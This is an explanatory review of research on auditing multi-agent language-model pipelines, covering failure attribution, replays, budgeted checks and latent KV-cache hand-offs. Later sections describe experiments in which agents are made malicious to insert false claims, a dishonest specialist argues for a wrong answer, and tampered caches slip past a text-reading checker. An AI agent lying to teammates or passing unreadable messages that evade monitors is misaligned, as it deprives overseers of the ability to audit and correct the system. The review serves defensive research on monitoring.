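Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of real-world questions for AI assistants. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled a team of GPT-4o agents for each of 126 runs. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system with an orchestrator and specialists for jobs such as web browsing and reading files.

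Three experts read the logs and recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for the failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed those cases until everyone agreed. Then each checked another's work. Labelling took 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per run. The experts judged what would have happened if an agent had acted correctly but did not rerun the systems to check, so a score on Who&When measures agreement with their opinion.

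Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the mistake that made a run fail. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats the choice within that half until one step remains.

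The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the judging model was not given the right answer to the original question. It includes EMFA, a 2026 system that Liao and colleagues built on the same model, GPT-4o.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
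| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| EMFA | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |

On the generated teams, all three original methods were worse than chance at finding the step where a run went wrong. Chance is fairly high because those runs have at most ten steps. On the longest Magentic-One runs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Reading the whole log was much better at identifying the agent than the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because an agent may act many times and a method gets credit for naming it at any of those steps. Knowing the agent is also of limited use to an auditor choosing which hand-off to monitor. If the web-browsing agent exchanged twenty messages with other agents, the auditor still does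 not know which one to check.

The weak methods were more useful in aggregate. Across the Magentic-One runs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. An auditor can therefore learn from a large set of failures which agent needs attention, even if many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

EMFA starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces backwards through the information that step relied on. A model then marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where they corrected it. EMFA separately looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. These searches produce at most four suspects, and the model judges which one, if repaired, would have saved the run. Without the loop search, step accuracy on the generated teams fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. Since EMFA uses GPT-4o, most of its advantage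 over the 2025 methods probably comes from the procedure rather than the model. Step accuracy was lower with the newer models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, possibly because Liao and colleagues developed the procedure with GPT-4o.

### BLADE: checking how each agent used its sources

A map of which step relied on which does not show where an error began. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with a question about which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. A later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake. The map links the program's output to the agent's report, and the report to the answer, but it would look the same if the program had been wrong and both later steps had copied its error. BLADE therefore also checks how each step used its source.

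BLADE first reconstructs the links between events in the log. For each event, a model called Jev is given a multiple-choice question about which earlier event this one mainly relies on, with "none" as an option. Jev returns a probability for each option instead of text. Three similar questions cover whether the event repeats, contradicts or repairs an earlier one. BLADE keeps the links with a probability of at least 0.3.

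BLADE then chooses which hand-offs to audit. If it checked every pair of events, the number of judgements would grow with the square of the log's length, so it keeps at most two likely sources for each event. A source can be many steps back. For example, the writing agent's recommendation may rely mainly on a note from the start of the run, even if the orchestrating agent sent the most recent message.

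Jev next labels how the receiving event used each source. It has the whole log and the requirements in the original task, and it checks whether the source concerns the right entity, period, unit and scope. The nine labels are shown here with invented cases from the invoice pipeline.

| Label | What the writing agent does with the retrieval agent's note |
|---|---|
| Faithful use | Reports the March payment correctly |
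| Unverified adoption | Turns "the supplier may have resent an old invoice" into a fact |
| Inapplicable use | Relies on a payment to a different supplier |
| Misinterpretation | Reads the payment as a refund |
| Propagation | Repeats a wrong date from the note |
| Correction | Notices the wrong date and fixes it |
| Correction with new error | Fixes the date but changes the amount |
| Unrelated | Does not use the note |
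| Unknown | Leaves no sign in the log of how it used the note |

In the birthplaces example, the agent's report is labeled "misinterpretation" because the agent misread the program's output, and the final answer is labeled "propagation" because it repeats the report's mistake. These labels identify the report as the source of the error.

Finally, Jev reads the whole log again, together with the links and any problematic labels, and chooses the decisive step. It is told that the labels may be wrong. It can choose any event, including one without a label, because a misreading may be harmless or corrected by a later step, and the decisive error may be a bad plan that misuses no source. *DeFA* (2026), a similar method, instead makes its final choice from a narrower set of candidate steps.

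BLADE's labels describe how a text appears to use its source. They do not replace a swap test.

### How well BLADE works

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and from three systems in Who&When Pro, a 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues. The makers of Who&When Pro replay a successful run up to some step, insert one error and let the system continue. If the run then fails, the inserted error is the decisive one. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), the benchmark has 12,326 such labels.

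Guo and colleagues had to clean these logs first. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, an internal progress record still contained the original instruction at the step where the benchmark's makers had inserted the error. A method could have found the error by checking where the record and the logged instruction differed, without understanding the failure.

BLADE averaged 57.6% step accuracy across the five sets of runs, compared with 52.0% when Jev read the whole log at once, a gain of 5.6 points (95% interval 2.8 to 8.6). BLADE had the best step accuracy on three sets and tied with binary search on the other two.

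Accuracy varied far more between sets of runs than between methods. BLADE found the decisive step in 80.9% of Magentic-One runs with an injected error, but in only 31.0% of Magentic-One runs that failed naturally. Length probably explains part of the difference, since accuracy fell to 56.1% on injected runs with more than seven agent steps, and natural runs have up to 130. Natural failures also seem to include more cases where an agent used information badly but this did not decide the outcome. The agent decisions that BLADE flagged as possible new errors were the decisive step 59.5% of the time in injected runs, but 11.9% of the time across Who&When, which contains only natural failures.

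An auditor of a real pipeline faces natural failures, so 31.0% is the more relevant figure, but it is imprecise because it comes from only 58 runs. It represents 18 correct answers, compared with 14 for reading the log at once and 18 for binary search. EMFA's 32.8% represents 19, so the two systems are effectively level on these runs.

Adding the links alone to the log helped unevenly, changing step accuracy by +3.5 points on the natural Magentic-One runs, +1.6 on the generated teams, +1.3 on a debate system called DyLAN and −0.3 on the injected Magentic-One runs. Adding the audit labels then raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets, correcting 34 verdicts and making 5 correct ones wrong. When Guo and colleagues attached the same links and labels to the wrong pairs of events, most of the gain disappeared, which suggests that Jev was using their content and not just benefiting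 from a longer prompt.

Auditing more hand-offs did not reliably help. BLADE audited 13% to 23% as many hand-offs as an exhaustive version, yet matched or beat it on three of the four sets. On DyLAN, auditing each event's most recent predecessors instead of its most likely sources cut the share of labels that fell on the decisive step from 28.4% to 15.0% and lowered accuracy by two points. The procedure cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs, so an auditor can afford to use it on every failure.

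### What fuller traces add

BLADE can only check a hand-off against what the log recorded, and Who&When logs omit the prompts and messages that the agents received. As the first section showed, the automated investigator that Chen and colleagues tested was less accurate without such inputs. Removing the description of the system, which included its agents' roles and tools, also lowered step accuracy from 30% to 23%, and removing the inputs as well lowered it to 17%.

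Early errors are hard to find even with a complete trace. On Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% for decisive errors in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Most of the decisive errors came early. An early error, such as a badly divided task, may have no visible effect until much later, while a late one often contradicts something nearby in the log.

The best way to read a log may also depend on how much it records. On these traces, reading the whole log at once found the step where the run went wrong in 28.1% of runs, compared with 16.7% for reading step by step, which reverses the ranking on Who&When. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer inputs were too much for the model to handle when it read them step by step.

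Experts also disagree about these cases. Before discussion, agreement among Chen and colleagues' annotators was 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So a method could score far below 100% and still be about as good as a single expert.

### Rerunning the failure

Someone reading a log can only imagine what would have happened if a step had been corrected. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* argues that many attribution methods define the decisive step by its effect on the outcome but never carry out the correction. EMFA is one of these methods, since its "counterfactual verification" is a model's opinion about a repair. It is also hard to tell how many studies intervene in a run. Two language models classified 41 papers on agent failures by whether the researchers had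 changed a run's history or state partway through. One counted 22 and the other, using a stricter criterion, counted 13.

*VERSE* (2026), a system for improving agent software, reports that in a study of coding agents, reading a trace identified the kind of failure far more reliably than it identified the failing step. The system therefore uses replay to locate the step.

*AgenTracer* (2025) uses reruns to produce training data. It inserts faults into successful runs and keeps the faults that cause a failure. In failed runs, it corrects one step at a time to find the earliest correction that leads to success. This produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems, which *AgenTracer* uses to train a small model to find the faulty step from the log alone. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, the trained model found the step in 37.3% of Who&When's generated-team runs and 20.7%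 of its Magentic-One runs, which was better than the three original methods but worse than EMFA.

*Repairs for Whom?* (2026) points out that the corrections in AgenTracer come from a model that knows the right answer. An auditor who uses them may therefore blame the wrong step. In the failed invoice run, an auditor could replace the writing agent's message with "the company paid for these chairs in March", and the approver would probably reject the invoice. But the writing agent had never seen the March row, so this correction adds information it didn't have. Before replaying a correction, an auditor should check that the agent could have produced it from its own inputs.

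*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) describes FAMAS, which reruns the whole failed task several times without correcting anything and uses a language model to group equivalent actions across the logs. It then applies spectrum analysis, a software debugging technique that ranks an action as more suspicious the more it occurs in failed runs and the less it occurs in successful ones. If the retrieval agent searches by invoice number in nearly every failed run and by supplier in nearly every successful one, the search by invoice number ranks high.

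This method does not require anyone to propose a correction. However, it finds correlations, so an action that merely accompanies the real error also ranks high. It also requires a record of which runs succeeded, and it has nothing to compare if every repetition fails in the same way.

### Several errors in one run

Some failures have more than one cause. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), a method for teaching robots to recover from failures, gives the example of a tool call with an invalid argument name. Correcting the name makes the call work and reveals that the agent had chosen the wrong tool.

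Whether sources are redundant or complementary, as described in the first section, affects the search for a decisive error. Suppose the ledger note and the supplier's email each show that the company paid in March, and the agents lose both. These sources are redundant, so restoring either one rescues the run. Both losses are therefore decisive, and the earlier one counts as the decisive error under the definition. If the sources are complementary, the approver needs both to recognise the duplicate, and restoring only one does not rescue the run. Neither loss is then decisive, and a search that corrects one step at a time finds nothing, so the auditor has to correct the two steps together.

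Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, study how one error leads to another. They start from traces in which annotators have marked every error and its type. If errors of type A usually come before errors of type B, and B is more common in traces that contain A, they treat A as a possible cause of B. To test this, a model rewrites the step that contains A so that the error disappears, and then continues the run. The effect of A on B is

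effect = share of runs with B originally − share of runs with B after the repair of A

They average this over the runs in which a second model confirms that the repair removed A. A third judgement is whether B is still there. In one of the relations that passed the test, repairing formatting errors reduced later failures to handle context. The results suggest which errors to fix first, since repairing an early type can prevent several later ones.

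During these reruns, Hou and colleagues keep all tool outputs fixed. This removes one source of random variation but hides any effect that passes through a tool. If the retrieval agent's error was a badly worded ledger query, the repaired query still returns the old result without the March row, so the query wrongly appears not to matter.

Their graph of error types helps a model notice errors more than it helps locate them. On one set of traces, Gemini-2.5-Pro's F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) for naming error types rose from 33.5 to 42.1 with the graph. Its accuracy in locating errors fell from 35.7% to 30.2%, and only 15.3% of its answers had both the type and the place right. An auditor could use such a graph to decide what to look for, but would need another method to find the hand-off.

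### What a replay establishes

A replay shows how often a particular system succeeds when it continues from a particular corrected step. The result may change with a different model in the same role, because a more capable writing agent might have recovered from the bad note without any correction. The agents also vary from run to run, so a single successful replay is weak evidence.

*Repairs for Whom?* reports that DoVer, a debugging system, accepts a correction if two of three replays succeed. Suppose a task has a 30% chance of succeeding on any rerun, with or without a correction. A useless correction then passes with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. If the auditor tries one useless correction at each of ten steps, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.784¹⁰, or about 91%. *VERSE* counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds, which lowers these chances to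 9% for one useless correction and about 61% for at least one of ten. The paired placebo in *ReplayRCA* addresses the problem more directly, because replaying the original action shows how often the task succeeds without a correction.

Measuring a moderate effect by replaying runs takes many model calls. Chen and colleagues' Magentic-One runs averaged 29 calls. Replaying from every step 20 times with a correction and 20 times with a placebo would take about 17,000 calls for a single failure, since each replay would cover half the run on average. Reruns can also be hard to interpret because, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out, later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. That paper instead edits what an agent had in its context at one decision. An auditor could do the same to test the writing agent alone, but would learn only whether its recommendation changed, not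 whether the approver would have acted differently.

An auditor needs fewer replays if they read the log first and replay only the steps most likely to be at fault. When Chen and colleagues tried this with their automated investigator, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. The gain may be small partly because replay can only confirm a step that the reading has already suggested. Confirmation is still useful to the auditor, because a step chosen from the log is a hypothesis, and a comparison with placebo replays can show whether correcting that step would have changed the outcome.

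### Placing checks before a failure

An investigator of a past failure can examine any step, but someone supervising a live system has to act before the damage is done. In *ReplayRCA*, the live supervisor can intervene only at checkpoints just before irreversible actions. In the invoice pipeline, the obvious checkpoint is just before payment. But by then the checker has to review the whole run, and if it finds an error, much of the work may need redoing. Checking every message would catch errors earlier but take more work.

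Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, propose a way to spread a limited number of checks. They represent a run as a graph in which each node is an output, such as a message, a tool result or a summary, and each arrow leads to a later output that depends on it. Every output gets a weight:

weight = rounds since the last check of the agent that produced it × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it)

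An output's exposure is its own weight plus the weights of earlier outputs that reach it without passing through a check. The system's total exposure is the sum of the exposures of all outputs. BRA-Audit places checks one at a time, each where it lowers this total most, until the budget runs out. In the last round, one check always goes to the agent that produces the final result.

Suppose the company divides the retrieval work between a ledger agent and an email agent. Each writes a note, the orchestrating agent combines the notes into a summary, and the writing agent turns the summary into a recommendation. All four agents had a check in the previous round, so the first factor is 1 for each. Two later outputs depend on each note, and each note has a weight of 3. The summary has a weight of 2 and the recommendation a weight of 1.

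With no checks before the recommendation, the exposures are 3 for each note, 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 for the summary and 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 for the recommendation, a total of 23. The budget allows two checks. One has to go to the recommendation, which leaves the total at 23 because nothing comes after it. The table shows the total for each possible position of the other check, and how the totals change if the ledger agent's last check was three rounds ago, which triples the weight of its note.

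| Place of the other check | Total, all agents checked last round | Total, ledger agent last checked three rounds ago |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 41 |
| Ledger note | 17 | 23 |
| Email note | 17 | 35 |
| Summary | 15 | 27 |

If all agents were checked recently, the best place to check is the summary, which combines the two notes. After a long gap between checks, it is better to check the ledger note directly. A checker at the summary also reads both notes, so it could detect that the summary omits something from them. It could detect that the ledger note omits the March payment only if the graph includes the raw search result as a separate output.

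The weights do not reflect how often an agent makes mistakes or how much its information matters to the decision. An auditor who has traced past failures could adjust for this, for example by multiplying each weight by the agent's share of past decisive errors. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that even imperfect attribution methods can estimate these shares.

### How well budgeted checks work

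To test BRA-Audit, Wang and colleagues made 20% of the agents malicious, with instructions to insert false claims and make the task fail. On AgentsNet, a set of coordination problems, the attack lowered the average score from 0.816 to 0.441, and BRA-Audit brought it back to 0.821. PeerGuard, which inspects agents in every round, reached 0.836 but used about 66,000 tokens per run, compared with 55,000 for BRA-Audit. A run with no attack and no checks used 27,000 tokens, about half as many as BRA-Audit.

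Across the three test settings, BRA-Audit used 17.2% to 40.6% fewer tokens than PeerGuard and a method in which agents debate their answers. It saved much less compared with some other systems. On a set of 150 logic questions, TrinityGuard, which uses preassigned monitors, matched BRA-Audit's accuracy of 86.0% with less than 2% more tokens.

Wang and colleagues also compared BRA-Audit's placement of checks with random placement when 40% of outputs were checked. Accuracy on the logic questions was 86.0% with BRA-Audit and 82.0% with random placement, a difference of six questions. On open-ended research tasks, BRA-Audit scored 0.902 and random placement scored 0.821. When only 20% of outputs were checked, BRA-Audit's accuracy on the logic questions was 76.0%, lower than random placement achieved with twice as many checks.

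These attacks insert false statements, which a checker can compare with other text. The failures in the hidden-profile experiments came largely from facts that no agent mentioned, and a checker that reads only what the agents wrote is less likely to detect those. BRA-Audit's results therefore provide little evidence about omissions.

Checking more outputs also raises more false alarms. On clean runs of the logic questions, BRA-Audit raised none when it checked 20% of outputs, but it wrongly flagged 4.7% of runs when it checked 40% and 12.0% when it checked everything. On the research tasks, the last two rates were 6.0% and 16.0%. If one invoice in a hundred leads to a real failure and the checks catch every one, someone has to review almost five false alarms for each real one at a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, and about twelve at 12.0%.

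## Agents that pass internal states instead of text

Checks like BRA-Audit's rely on reading what agents produce, but in some pipelines agents hand off work without a written message. In a latent hand-off, one model passes its internal numbers to another instead of text. The technique is new and works only where the operator has direct access to the models' internals.

### How one model continues from another's state

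A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer of the model transforms these numbers, and a layer's output for a token is called a hidden state. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each layer also computes a key and a value for every token. When the model processes a later token, the keys help determine how much weight each earlier token's value gets. The model stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

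A sender can pass on embeddings, hidden states or a KV cache. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 works in this area. CIPHER, for example, sends a probability-weighted average of the embeddings of all the tokens the sender considered, so the receiver also gets the alternatives that the sender would have dropped when writing text. Interlat sends hidden states. A KV cache is the largest of the three, and it lets the receiver continue as if it had processed the sender's context itself.

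Most of the evidence concerns LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built from several copies of one model. Each agent reads its instructions and the task. Instead of choosing a token, it takes its last hidden state h and feeds it back in as the next input, after a conversion:

e = hW, where W ≈ (pseudo-inverse of W_out) × W_in

The table W_in turns tokens into embeddings, and W_out turns hidden states into token scores. The conversion is meant to make a hidden state look like an ordinary embedding. After a few dozen of these latent steps, the system places the agent's whole KV cache in front of the next agent's, and only the last agent writes text.

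In the invoice pipeline, the retrieval agent would read the forty ledger rows, take its latent steps and pass its cache to the writing agent. The writing agent would have access to all forty rows and to whatever the retrieval agent had computed about them. The log would contain the retrieval agent's instructions, the rows and the final recommendation. The steps between the rows and the recommendation would consist of millions of numbers, which a person cannot read. An auditor could see that the March payment had entered the pipeline, but not whether the retrieval agent had recognised it as a payment for the same chairs.

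### What developers hope to gain

When agents communicate in text, the sender has to generate a message token by token, and the receiver has to process it again from the start. Writing also discards information. Liu estimates that choosing one token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it can hold more than 40,000 bits. These figures compare capacity, and Liu cautions that a larger message may not contain more useful information.

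Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. They report that it was about four times as fast as the same agents communicating in text and generated 71% to 84% fewer tokens. Average accuracy was 2.8% higher than with text when the agents worked in sequence, and 4.6% higher when specialists reported to a summariser. They attribute the gains to richer reasoning and a lossless hand-off, and support this with a proof that a receiver given the cache produces the same output as one given the sender's outputs directly. The proof shows that the information is available to the receiver, but not that the receiver uses it.

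### Why the replacement has to be a real message

Two groups checked that attribution in 2026 with a swap test. They replaced the sender's message with one the same sender had produced for a different question, and left the receiver's instructions, question and settings unchanged. The replacement came through the same interface and had the same or nearly the same length. If the receiver uses the message's information about its question, accuracy should fall.

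Deleting the message would be a less fair control because it would remove the sender's instructions, its general reasoning, and the additional positions the receiver can attend to, along with the facts about the receiver's question. Random noise would also be a problem because the receiver has never processed anything like it and may break down.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) measured how misleading these controls can be. On MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, replacing the cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 14.7 points, and replacing it with random numbers of the same average and spread lowered accuracy to zero. Using a cache from a different medical question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, which could be chance. An auditor who only tried zeros would have concluded that the message contained important facts about the patient.

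### The first audit: separating content from presence

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, audited LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, science questions from ARC-Challenge and competition problems from MATH-500. The receiver answered each question under four conditions: with no message, with the sender's message about that question, with the sender's message about another question, and with a message it had generated itself using the same amount of computation. For the third condition, they averaged the results over four different replacement messages.

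They defined five measures:

- **Positive signalling:** whether a classifier can tell from the message if the sender's own answer was correct.
- **Positive listening:** how far the receiver's predictions shift when it gets the message instead of nothing.
- **Causal influence:** how far they shift when it gets the right message instead of another question's.
- **Content-attributable gain:** the difference in accuracy between the right message and another question's.
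- **Self-substitution gap:** the difference in accuracy between the sender's message and the receiver's own.

The total effect of a message on accuracy is the effect of receiving another question's message plus the content-attributable gain. The table gives all three in percentage points.

| Task and model | Right message, compared with none | Another question's message, compared with none | Right message, compared with another question's |
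|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On GSM8K, receiving any message harmed the 4B model's performance, but content about the right question offset most of that harm, so the net effect was close to zero. On MATH-500, messages helped both models, but more than half of the 4B model's gain and about four fifths of the 8B model's gain remained when the message was about a different problem.

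On MATH-500, the 8B model scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with one it generated itself (95% interval 2.5 to 20 points), so its own message helped no more than having none. Yet a sender's message about the wrong problem still helped by 8 points. The sender's message therefore probably helped because it contained something general, such as the instructions to the earlier agents that are also in the cache, and not a solution to the problem. On GSM8K, the 4B model did about as well with its own message as with the sender's, so the content was useful but did not have to come from a second agent.

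The size of the shift in the receiver's predictions was a poor guide to whether accuracy improved. Some runs on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge had large shifts in the first predicted token but no gain in accuracy, while some on MATH-500 had small shifts and a clear gain.

The MATH-500 samples were small, with a single run on 60 problems for the 4B model and 40 for the 8B model. A gain of 6.67 points for the 4B model is a difference of four problems. For the 8B model, the gain from content could be zero.

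### The second audit: when the receiver needs the message

If a swap changes nothing, the channel may have failed to deliver the content, or the receiver may not have needed it. Cheng and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding a task that the receiver could not solve alone. The sender saw a list of four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word. The receiver saw only one of the words and had to say which of the four names went with it. The researchers generated a random list for each question, so the receiver had to get the answer from the sender or guess, with a 25% chance of being right.

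They tested LatentMAS and two other published systems. KVComm sends the cache from selected layers only, and C2C uses a trained converter to pass a cache between two different models. The table shows accuracy over 1,500 answers per condition, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver.

| Message the receiver got | LatentMAS | KVComm | C2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache for the right list | 100% | 31.6% | 23.0% |
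| Cache for another question's list | 11.1% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| Cache for a list that cannot answer the question | 24.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Cache blanked with zeros | 1.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |
| The list as text in its own prompt | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With LatentMAS, the receiver used the content of the cache. When it got another question's cache, it usually gave the correct answer to that other question, so it scored below chance. The result also held for four other models, although Mistral-Nemo-12B scored only about 85% with the right cache. It held, too, when the researchers rewrote the lists as short paragraphs.

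KVComm delivered a little of the content, even though the researchers had chosen its layers using examples of the same task. They detected none delivered by C2C. C2C's score was much higher with a real cache than with a blanked one, so a deletion test would have suggested that it worked. They tested one released version of C2C and do not dispute its reported gains on other benchmarks.

The content of LatentMAS's messages made little difference on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problems alone. Cheng and colleagues ran 500 questions five times in each condition, with three sizes of Qwen3 on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge and the 8B model on MedQA. Giving the receiver the right cache instead of another question's changed scores by −0.44 to +1.52 points. They showed statistically that each difference was smaller than 2.8 points, LatentMAS's reported average gain over text, so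 question-specific content cannot account for a gain of that size on these tasks. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, they found no benefit from the right cache but could not rule out a 2.8-point benefit.

In both audits, Qwen3-4B benefited somewhat from content on GSM8K, by 1.5 points in the larger audit and 5.2 in the smaller one. The second audit did not include competition mathematics, which showed the largest gain from content in the first. A second agent's latent reasoning may still help on problems that are hard for the receiver.

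### Where the rest of the gain comes from

In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) investigated why LatentMAS outperforms a single agent. They ran a version in which the final agent received the question and the earlier agents' instructions but none of their latent steps. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| What the final agent received | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
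| The question alone | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| The earlier agents' prompts | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| The earlier agents' prompts and latent steps | 72.9% | 64.2% |
| The earlier agents' text messages | 80.6% | 83.0% |

With the prompts alone, the system performed better than the single agent, but adding the latent steps made it perform worse than the single agent. The largest losses were in programming, where the agents wrote much more invalid code. On HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 29.9%.

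The conversion W caused part of the accuracy loss. Qwen3-4B uses the same table for input and output, so W barely changes the hidden state. Qwen3-8B has separate tables, and W reproduces its embeddings badly. Removing W restored most of the accuracy the 8B model had lost.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zou and colleagues, who found that W improved accuracy and measured 80.5% for the 8B model on HumanEval+. Zou and colleagues tuned their settings, while Yang and colleagues used 20 latent steps per agent for this comparison. In separate tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B became less accurate as the number of steps increased from 1 to 80. Tuning may explain some of the gap, but a system whose accuracy depends so heavily on its settings needs testing in the configuration a company actually runs.

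### Split evidence and a dishonest specialist

Latent hand-offs should help most when each agent has facts that the others lack. Brito and Baquero (2026) tested this in *When Latent Agents Lie*, using Qwen3-4B on the 65 HiddenBench tasks. Specialists with different facts each wrote a short statement for a checker to read. A coordinator then answered from these statements in the text version and from the specialists' KV caches in the latent version.

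With honest specialists, the coordinator gave exactly the right answer in 33.8% of latent runs and 23.1% of text runs. This difference of seven tasks could be due to chance, but Qwen3-8B showed a larger difference. The 4B model also did better with caches on 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, scoring 45.0% with caches and 24.4% with text. The specialists' statements were short, so longer text messages might have narrowed the gap.

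Brito and Baquero then made one specialist in each task argue for a wrong answer. The latent version's accuracy fell to 23.1%, from 32.3% in a matched run with honest specialists, but this drop could also be chance. The text version scored 32.3%, higher than with honest specialists, which suggests that 65 tasks are too few to compare how lying affects the two channels.

The results were much clearer when they tampered with the specialist's cache and left its visible statement alone. Two kinds of tampering reduced the latent version's accuracy to zero, while a third did no harm. Comparable tampering with the text version left its accuracy at about 30%. A checker that read the visible statements had no access to the altered caches, and removing the specialists it rejected raised accuracy only to about 15%. The checker was also poor at detecting lies in text, rejecting 33 of the 65 dishonest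 statements and 89 of the 188 honest ones.

A cryptographic signature protects the cache better. The sender signs a record of the cache, and the coordinator rejects any cache that no longer matches its record. In replays of recorded runs, this check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. When the coordinator ignored the specialist whose cache was rejected and used the others, it scored 33.8%, the same as when every specialist was honest. That specialist's private facts were supposed to be necessary, so the unchanged score suggests that the coordinator had often not been using them.

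A signature shows that nobody changed the cache after the sender signed it, but a dishonest sender can sign a misleading cache. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) addresses part of this gap with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the cache's numbers that requires a secret key to produce. In one test, the watermark check verified all 1,500 hand-offs without a false alarm. Neither method checks whether the cache's contents are true. A compromised agent that still has its key can watermark a bad cache, and later checks along the pipeline only partly catch this.

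### Whether the savings justify an unreadable channel

Liu considers latent hand-offs reasonable when closely linked agents run on compatible models, the user does not need to see the message, and speed is critical. Liu prefers text when people must review the exchange or when it crosses between organisations. By this standard, the invoice pipeline should use text, because someone may later have to justify a refusal to pay.

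The savings also depend on where the agents run. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) identifies the full cache as the main communication burden in systems like LatentMAS. In Brito and Baquero's HiddenBench runs, the caches came to about 279 megabytes per task, and the latent version took an estimated 2.4 seconds, compared with 3.0 for text. Sending the caches over a one-gigabit network would add another 2.2 seconds, making the latent version slower than text. Latent links can also reduce safety. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) found that links trained only on harmless data used 30% to 53% fewer tokens than text but raised average scores for complying with harmful requests by 8 to 29 points.

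Supporters of latent hand-offs can argue that auditors only need to be able to decode a message when something goes wrong. LatentMAS has a debug mode that converts an agent's latent steps into text. But the text may be fluent and still omit information the receiver used or add information the sender never represented. An auditor could first test the decoder on lists like those of Cheng and colleagues, where the right content is known. The auditor could then replace a cache with its decoded text and check whether the receiver still makes the same decision. Decoding every hand-off would undo much of the efficiency gain, so it suits samples and investigations better than continuous monitoring. The operator must also either store the caches, which take up 2.8 terabytes for 10,000 tasks of that size, or keep the inputs and software needed to recreate them exactly.

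Swap tests do not require decoding, but they show only that a message matters, not what information it contains. Suppose the auditor replaces the retrieval agent's cache for the chairs with one for a genuine invoice, and the writing agent switches from rejection to payment. The March payment may have caused the change, but so may the supplier's name or the age of the invoice. To narrow down the cause, the auditor can change only the March row, have the retrieval agent produce a new cache and swap that in. Zhang and Emu suggest starting from another question's message and restoring the original layer by layer or section by section. This shows which part of the cache changes the answer, but not what that part means.

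Where the auditor makes the swap also matters. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), as in LatentMAS, each agent adds its own cache to the one it inherited, so the last of four agents receives the accumulated state of the other three. Swapping everything at the last hand-off tests all three senders together. To find out which hand-off needs monitoring, the auditor has to replace each agent's contribution separately. Timing can matter too, so *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) varies both which message arrives and when, using models that refine a whole text over several passes.

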